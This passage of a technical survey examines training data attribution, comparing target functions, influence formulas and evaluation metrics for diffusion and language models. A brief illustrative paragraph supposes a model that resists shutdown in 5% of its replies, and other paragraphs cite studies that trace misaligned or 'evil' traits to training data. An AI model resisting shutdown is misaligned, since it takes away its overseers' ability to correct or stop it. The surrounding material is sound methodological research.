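In *Diffusion Attribution Score*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024) object to using the loss as a target. The loss measures how far a prediction is from the true noise, so two models can make very different predictions and have the same loss. Suppose a model trained on cats and dogs generates a cat. If we remove all the cats and retrain, the same starting noise may produce a dog, even though the loss hardly changes.

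They propose a different target, the average squared difference between the predictions of the two models:

E‖ε̂(xₜ, t) − ε̂′(xₜ, t)‖²

Here ε̂′ is the prediction of a model retrained without the training example. As a test, they generated 60 images with a CIFAR-2 model and regenerated them after removing 1,000 random training images. The pixel distance between the old and new images correlated at 0.257 with the change in loss and at 0.485 with the change in predicted noise. This supports the objection, although 60 images is a small sample and even the change in predicted noise leaves most of the variation in pixel distance unexplained.

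A squared difference has no sign, so the new target shows how much a training image matters but not whether the image makes the query more or less likely. The scores for individual images also don't sum to the score for removing them together. Suppose removing one training image raises a predicted value by 3 and removing another lowers it by 3. Each image scores 9, for a total of 18, but removing both may leave the value unchanged.

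Lin and colleagues nevertheless evaluate their method by its LDS for the loss. With 100 steps on held-out CIFAR-2 images, it scored 43.08, compared with 33.74 for D-TRAK. They argue that the loss and the squared difference rank retrained models in the same order, but they assume that the retrained model predicts the noise as well as any model could. If that were true, removing training images could never increase the loss on a query, yet Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that it nearly always does.

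The LDS result is therefore evidence that the score predicts the loss, not that it predicts the squared difference. Removing images provides better evidence for the method's intended purpose. On CIFAR-2, removing the method's top 1,000 images gave a pixel distance of 10.58, compared with 8.97 for D-TRAK.

### Comparing functions with the rest of the method fixed

*Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (Liu, Serrà and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar function that also works for newer kinds of diffusion model. Its method, TID, sums all the values in the model's output, differentiates the sum and squares the resulting influence score. The sum is another substitute, since the target is the change in the whole output. Apart from a constant factor, the sum is the same as the average of the predicted values, which Zheng and colleagues had tried.

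Liu and colleagues removed the top 2% of training images for each query, retrained from scratch and regenerated the queries. They measured how reliably these pictures differed from the originals more than pictures regenerated after random removal. A value of 0.5 means no better than random removal, and 1 means perfect separation. On CIFAR-10, TID scored 0.835, compared with 0.762 for the Diffusion Attribution Score and 0.671 for D-TRAK. They then changed one part of TID at a time:

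| Change to TID | Result on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.835 |
| Squared norm instead of summed output | 0.814 |
| Loss instead of summed output | 0.757 |
| Different noise for the query and the training images | 0.758 |
| Gradients not scaled to unit length | 0.783 |
| Curvature matrix similar to that of Mlodozeniec and colleagues | 0.792 |

The loss did clearly worse than the other two functions, even with the same curvature matrix. The gap between the squared norm and the summed output is small, given that the standard error for TID is about 0.03.

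This comparison is less paradoxical than the D-TRAK result because Liu and colleagues measured changes in the image, and the loss gradient is not the gradient of that quantity. All three functions were substitutes for it, and the loss performed worst.

### Why the substitute works

D-TRAK may do well because it also replaces TRAK's curvature matrix, which is inaccurate when built from loss gradients. The loss gradient works well with EK-FAC, which supports this explanation. But Mlodozeniec and colleagues compared a matrix built from loss gradients with their preferred matrix, using the same layer-by-layer approximation for both, and theirs did only slightly better. Much of the improvement over TRAK may therefore come from replacing random projections with a layer-by-layer approximation, not from the choice of matrix.

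Liu and colleagues found the opposite. TID did worse with the kind of matrix that Mlodozeniec and colleagues prefer. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because TID builds its own matrix from gradients of the summed output instead of the loss, and the two groups judged success differently.

The loss gradient is an average over random noise, so a few samples may estimate it badly. Suppose the model predicts 0.9 for one pixel in two samples where the true noise is 1.0 and 0.8. The factor 2(ε̂ − ε) in the loss gradient is −0.2 in the first sample and +0.2 in the second. If ∇ε̂ is similar in both, the two contributions cancel and the estimate is mostly noise. The gradient of the squared norm has the factor 2ε̂ instead, which is 1.8 in both samples, so its contributions don't cancel.

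If this explanation is right, the loss gradient should gain more from extra samples. Zheng and colleagues' results fit this prediction. The table shows the LDS on held-out images, computed with more gradient dimensions than in the first table. The rows for eight models average the scores over models that were each trained on a random half of the data.

| Data | Models | Loss, 10 steps | Norm, 10 steps | Loss, 100 steps | Norm, 100 steps |
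|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 1 | 11.42 | 26.79 | 23.59 | 33.74 |
| CIFAR-2 | 8 | 13.36 | 28.07 | 28.59 | 35.42 |
| Paintings | 1 | 12.26 | 27.61 | 27.28 | 32.38 |
| Paintings | 8 | 16.63 | 30.21 | 33.91 | 34.24 |

For paintings, the squared norm's lead fell from about 15 points to almost nothing with 100 steps and eight models. For CIFAR-2 it fell by about half, so noise can't fully explain the lead there. The comparison by Liu and colleagues also supports the noise explanation, because using different noise for the query and the training images hurt TID as much as switching to the loss.

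The influence formula is a linear approximation that assumes a small change, but the LDS test removes half of the data. At a minimum of the training loss, the training gradients add up to zero, so the scores of all the training examples also add up to zero. The formula therefore predicts that removing a random half of the data will, on average, leave the loss on a query unchanged. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that it predicted increases and decreases about equally often, while the actual loss almost always increased.

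The formula is missing something, but that doesn't explain why a substitute predicts the target better. The LDS compares only the order of the retrained models, so an increase shared by all of them doesn't change it.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested non-linearity more directly by making a smaller change to the data. They retrained on all the images but gave a random subset half its usual weight. Each step's own gradient should have worked better if large changes were the problem, but for steps up to 200 it failed completely. The gradients at noisier steps still predicted the order of the models, but in reverse. In the retrained models, too, the error at one step now tended to rise when the error at another fell.

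The reversal suggests that the noisier steps work as substitutes because their errors are easier to predict and, when images are removed completely, happen to move with the errors at other steps. When the errors move in opposite directions, the noisier steps give the wrong answer.

The ablations suggest that noise and a poor curvature approximation contribute to D-TRAK's lead when the loss is the target. Neither fully explains why the loss gradient predicts the ELBO better than the ELBO's own gradient does, because the loss gradient still predicted it better when Mlodozeniec and colleagues used 250 samples per gradient and their improved curvature matrix.

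### The question stays the same

A substitute function can be useful even if nobody knows why it works, provided it predicts the original target. D-TRAK differentiates the squared norm of the predicted noise, and Zheng and colleagues tested how well this predicts the squared norm as well as the loss. With 100 steps on held-out CIFAR-2 images, the squared norm's gradients had an LDS of 30.81 for the loss but only 0.57 for the squared norm itself. So it would be wrong to describe the top-ranked images as the ones that most increase the size of the predicted noise.

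The Diffusion Attribution Score differs because Lin and colleagues want to replace the target as well as the calculation. A high LDS for the loss doesn't show which target, the loss or the change in predicted noise, better reflects what happens to an image.

A substitute function also needs testing on the kind of change that matters to the user. The reversed signs in the half-weight experiment show that a substitute validated by deleting images may fail when a developer only wants to give them less weight. Even if a substitute predicted the loss perfectly, the artist still wouldn't know whether the loss is a good guide to the probability of the picture.

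## What an attribution supports once its target is known

Researchers usually want to go from "these examples score highest" to "these examples are responsible for the behaviour". That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The target moves with the behaviour.
2. The score accurately estimates how much the target would change if the data changed.
3. That change is larger than the variation between training runs.
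4. The effect belongs to individual examples and not to their combination.

An attribution score is of little use for explaining a behaviour unless its target is closely related to that behaviour and the score estimates the target accurately. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) describes separating the target from the method of estimating it as a major lesson of recent work.

### Whether the target tracks the behaviour

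A target can correlate with a behaviour across ordinary models, but the correlation can fail when someone picks the examples with the highest scores. In Cowling's robot experiments, held-out error correlated with success across all the models, but not clearly among those trained on the same data. Ranking by score adds to the problem because it favours examples that affect the target by any route, including routes that do not affect the behaviour.

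The best way to test whether examples that raise the target also affect the behaviour is to retrain without them. Ruis et al., Dai et al. and Paulo et al. found that removing high-scoring examples changed the behaviour more than removing random ones. This supports the premise for the removed set as a whole, but not for each example in it. Many of the removed examples could have raised the target without affecting the behaviour, as long as the others caused the change.

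### Whether the score is accurate

For large networks, the usual methods can predict the target very badly. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, on training data with random 1% subsets removed. Existing methods ranked the retrained models by test loss no better than chance. Their own method reached an LDS of 0.97, so the changes were predictable and the existing methods failed because of their approximations. However, their method requires smooth training, in which slightly changing an example's weight changes the gradient only slightly. Many standard training set-ups aren't smooth, although researchers can often adapt them.

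Another objection is that influence functions may not estimate the effect of retraining. According to *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, Bae and colleagues showed that practical calculations can instead track, roughly, the response of a model that has to stay close to the trained one.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues answer part of this objection in their work on distributional attribution. They prove that if training lasts long enough, differentiating through the whole run gives nearly the same result as the influence formula, except for a component in directions where the loss is flat. The proof allows for many minima but assumes that the step sizes shrink and that training settles into one minimum. In a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, the two methods' predictions reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training, but this result doesn't compare either method's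 predictions with a retrained model.

### Variation between training runs

Suppose deleting a document lowers the log-probability of an answer by 0.01 on average, and the standard deviation of that log-probability across training runs on identical data is 0.1. A researcher would need about 800 runs with the document and 800 without it to make the average difference twice its standard error.

A low correlation with leave-one-out retraining is weak evidence against an attribution method. For the concrete network, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a correlation near zero when they compared predictions with individual retrained models, but it approached 0.9 when they averaged over hundreds of runs for each deletion.

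Averaging over training runs makes the score usable, but the conclusion is then about what the training procedure produces on average. Someone investigating a model already in use wants to know about that model. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error of a prediction into the squared distance between the prediction and the average result, and the variance between runs. A better method can reduce only the first. They remove the variance by fixing all the randomness in training.

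### Effects on the spread of results

An average over runs can also hide an effect completely. Suppose every run with a certain document gives the right answer a probability of 0.5, while without the document, half the runs give it 0.1 and half give it 0.9. The average is 0.5 either way, so the document has no influence on the mean, but it determines whether the runs agree.

Distributional attribution covers such cases. Let X be the target in a model trained on all the data, and Y the target in a model trained without a certain example. Both vary from run to run. Mlodozeniec and colleagues define an example's distributional influence as a difference between the distributions of X and Y, and they consider three versions:

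- mean influence = E(X) − E(Y)
- variance influence = Var(Y) − Var(X)
- Wasserstein influence = the Wasserstein distance between the distributions, which is roughly how far the values of one have to move to match the other

In a toy regression, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing its neighbour shifted the average only modestly but made predictions vary much more between training runs, and the neighbour was the most influential point by Wasserstein distance. The researchers also looked for handwritten digits whose removal would change the variance a lot and the mean very little. Retraining confirmed the predicted changes.

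They then measured how much the choice of statistic affects a ranking. They chose 20 random subsets, each a tenth of the training data, and trained 50 models without each subset. The table compares the resulting rankings of the subsets. Displacement is the total number of places the subsets have to move to turn one ranking into the other, with a maximum of 200. The last column gives the average displacement between two unrelated rankings.

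| | Mean and Wasserstein | Mean and variance | Unrelated rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of top tenth, concrete | 47% | 8% | 10% |
| Overlap of top tenth, digits | 54% | 11% | 10% |
| Displacement, concrete | 27 | 130 | 133 |
| Displacement, digits | 32 | 106 | 133 |

For the concrete dataset, knowing which subsets affect the mean barely helps predict which ones affect the variance. Noise may explain part of this, because 50 runs give only a rough estimate of a variance and the top tenth of 20 subsets is just two.

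The statistic taken over runs is therefore part of the target. "The log-probability of this answer" could mean its average, its spread or its value in one model, and a method can predict one well and another badly. In these experiments, only differentiating through training predicted changes in variance well. The ordinary LDS tests only the mean, so it can't show that a method predicts variance poorly. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) extends distributional methods to large language models.

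### Individual examples and groups

In 2019, Koh and colleagues tested influence functions on groups of examples. The predicted effects correlated well with the actual ones but could be far off in size. Later work has tried to correct the sum of individual scores, and the correction depends on the target.

Suppose a model has one parameter θ, currently at 0, and adding either of two near-identical examples would raise it by 1, while adding both would raise it by 2. If the target is θ itself, the separate effects add up to the joint effect. If the target is the loss ½(θ − 2)², one example lowers it from 2 to 0.5 and both lower it to 0, so the separate drops of 1.5 add up to 3, but the total drop is only 2. The influence function predicts a drop of 4 for both examples because it extends the initial slope linearly.

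Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a second term:

change in f ≈ ∇fᵀδ + ½ δᵀ H_f δ

Here δ is the total shift in the parameters and H_f contains the second derivatives of the target. The first term is the usual sum of scores. The second term includes a product for every pair of examples in the group, so it can account for overlap. In the toy case it contributes +2, which corrects the predicted drop from 4 to 2. If the target is linear in the parameters, the second term is zero.

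*Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) uses a more direct method, which it traces to Koh and colleagues' work on groups. The method estimates the parameters after a removal and then evaluates the target at those parameters. It should also work for targets without a usable gradient, such as accuracy.

Heo and colleagues retrained models without groups of similar examples, which are hard cases for summed scores. In all six combinations of dataset and model, their formula had a higher rank correlation with the actual effects than the plain sum did, by up to 0.67. The formula still assumes that parameter shifts add up, so it can't describe every interaction. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* instead learns interactions from retrained models. On controlled reasoning tasks, it predicted the results of training on unseen subsets better than linear, polynomial and kernel models.

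Better formulas don't help if the behaviour doesn't come from individual examples. Sindlinger and colleagues assume that the property they study comes from specific examples, and they call this an idealisation, since a model may instead combine what it learned from many examples. They chose grammatical phenomena that depend on a few words or rare sentence types, and they used their filtered models to test the assumption. Without such a test, it is safer to make a claim about the whole group, such as "these 60,000 sentences together matter for this rule", which can be true even if none of them matters much alone.

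### Testing one target against another

To find out whether the choice of target matters, a researcher can choose examples by target A, retrain without them, and measure both A and another target, B. The researcher then does the same with examples chosen by B, and compares both results with random removal over several runs. Choosing by A has four possible outcomes:

| A changes | B changes | Interpretation |
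|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The chosen examples matter for both targets |
| Yes | No | Influence on A doesn't carry over to B |
| No | Yes | The scores work for B, whatever they were meant to measure |
| No | No | The scores failed or the effect was too small to detect, so the test can't show how A and B are related |

The third outcome may look odd, but something similar happened with D-TRAK, whose scores predicted the loss and not the function it differentiates.

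Measuring only B does not explain a failure. Heo and colleagues selected 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. Their target was the likelihood of reference answers, but they graded the fine-tuned models on task performance. The table gives the scores as percentages averaged over five runs.

| Selection | School maths | Algebra | Common sense (HellaSwag) | Average of seven tasks |
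|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.75 | 24.65 | 56.46 | 63.00 |
| Summed influence | 19.35 | 20.63 | 48.66 | 57.31 |
| Influence with interactions | 52.69 | 30.94 | 63.43 | 66.85 |

Much of the problem was probably that the selected examples were redundant, rather than that likelihood is a poor guide to performance, because the interaction term raised the scores without changing the target. In a smaller experiment with handwritten digits, the researchers did measure the target, and summed influence was again worse than random selection because it picked examples from only a few classes.

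The target may still be part of the problem. LESS, which also uses likelihood gradients, scored 8.82% on the algebra questions. Guessing among their five options would give 20%, so the model may often have failed to answer in the required form. Reporting the likelihood of the reference answers after fine-tuning would show whether it rose while performance fell.

Complete tests of this kind are rare. Dai and colleagues came close by measuring how each removal affected the other grammatical phenomena, but all their targets had the same form and differed only in the sentences used. Kowal and colleagues measured instruction-following as well as the "evil" trait, but they ranked conversations only by influence on the trait.

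### How far rankings agree

Direct comparisons between targets on the same model are also scarce. The rankings must agree in some cases, such as the loss and log-odds of a single one-token answer. Kowal and colleagues found correlations of 0.37 to 0.45 between loss and concept-direction scores on three datasets, well below the 0.75 to 0.85 that Paulo and colleagues found when only the random seed changed. The two studies used different models and data, but changing the target seems to reorder examples more than changing the seed does.

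Changing only the method can reorder the documents even more. Schoenegger and Roth compared twelve methods, based on gradients, internal activations, text embeddings or shared words, by scoring 1,000 random documents for each fine-tuned model. The rank correlation between gradient methods and embedding methods was negligible. It was also negligible between plain gradient products and an influence function with a curvature matrix, even though both use the loss as the target.

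Yet within the gradient family, one method's scores could often predict with over 75% accuracy which of two random documents another method would rank higher. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that methods can agree on the relative importance of documents while disagreeing on the full ranking. For a single query, however, agreement on relative importance is almost the same thing as agreement on the full ranking. If two rankings order 75% of all pairs alike and 25% differently, their Kendall rank correlation is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

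A more likely explanation is that their predictor fits a separate weight for each query, and this weight can be negative, so it predicts equally well when one ranking is the reverse of the other. High accuracy could then occur alongside an average correlation near zero if the rankings agreed for some queries and were opposite for others. In that case, the same document could count as support under one method and as opposition under another.

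Schoenegger and Roth warn that people could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make. People could also pick the target this way, so it is best to fix the method and the target before looking at the scores.

### Three readings that fail

**Mistaking low loss for endorsement.** Given the prompt "Members of the Flat Earth Society believe that the Earth is", a good language model assigns "flat" a high probability, so the loss on that completion is low. When asked directly, the same model answers that the Earth is round. A history of the society might be the most influential document for the completion "flat", but that wouldn't mean the document gave the model a false belief. A target meant to trace endorsement should compare possible answers to the direct question or grade the model's answers.

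**Mistaking a negative score for a sign of harmful data.** A negative score means only that an example lowers the target. In the toy case from the first section, where the training data are 1, 2 and 6 and the target is the parameter, the scores are −2, −1 and 3, even though nothing is wrong with the 1 or the 2. Scores sum to zero at a minimum of the training loss, so even a flawless dataset has negative scores unless every score is zero.

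Some negative scores may also be noise. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) proposes that truly harmful examples are rare and that noise dominates the lowest scores. In its experiments, learning from the highest scores alone was more robust than using the lowest ones. But low scores can be informative. In Paulo and colleagues' experiment, the least influential bad advice had led to less misalignment than the rest of the data.

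A training example can strongly influence one answer without changing the model's disposition. Suppose a model resists shutdown in 5% of its replies, and one resisting reply has a probability of 0.1%. A training example could double the probability of that reply by taking the extra 0.1% from other resisting replies. The example would have a high score for that reply, but the model would still resist shutdown in 5% of its replies.

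Using more answers helps only if they are varied. Kowal and colleagues got similar results from the top answer and the top five, but they had selected all five for showing the trait strongly. Paulo and colleagues made a stronger case by computing influence from one type of question and testing misalignment on others.

### What to report

*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) deliberately leaves open whether "behaviour" means a loss, a prediction or something else. That is reasonable for a general theory, but readers of a particular attribution need to know:

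- the query, including which tokens of the output count
- the formula for the target, and the stand-in function if the method differentiates something else
- whether a positive score means that the example raises or lowers the target
- whether the result concerns one model, an average over runs or another statistic, and how many runs support it
- the change to the data, such as deleting one example, deleting a group or reducing a weight
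- the pool of examples searched, the curvature approximation and any rescaling of gradients
- the results of retraining, if any, with random removal as a comparison

When a model influences its own future training data, the description of the change also needs to specify whether the later data stayed fixed. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* points out that altering one record can alter everything the learner collects afterwards.

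With these details, a claim can be short: "Over 20 runs, deleting these 500 documents lowered the average log-probability of 'Warsaw' as the answer to this question by 0.3 more than deleting 500 random documents." This result doesn't show that each document contributed, or that deleting the documents would change how many capitals the model gets right.
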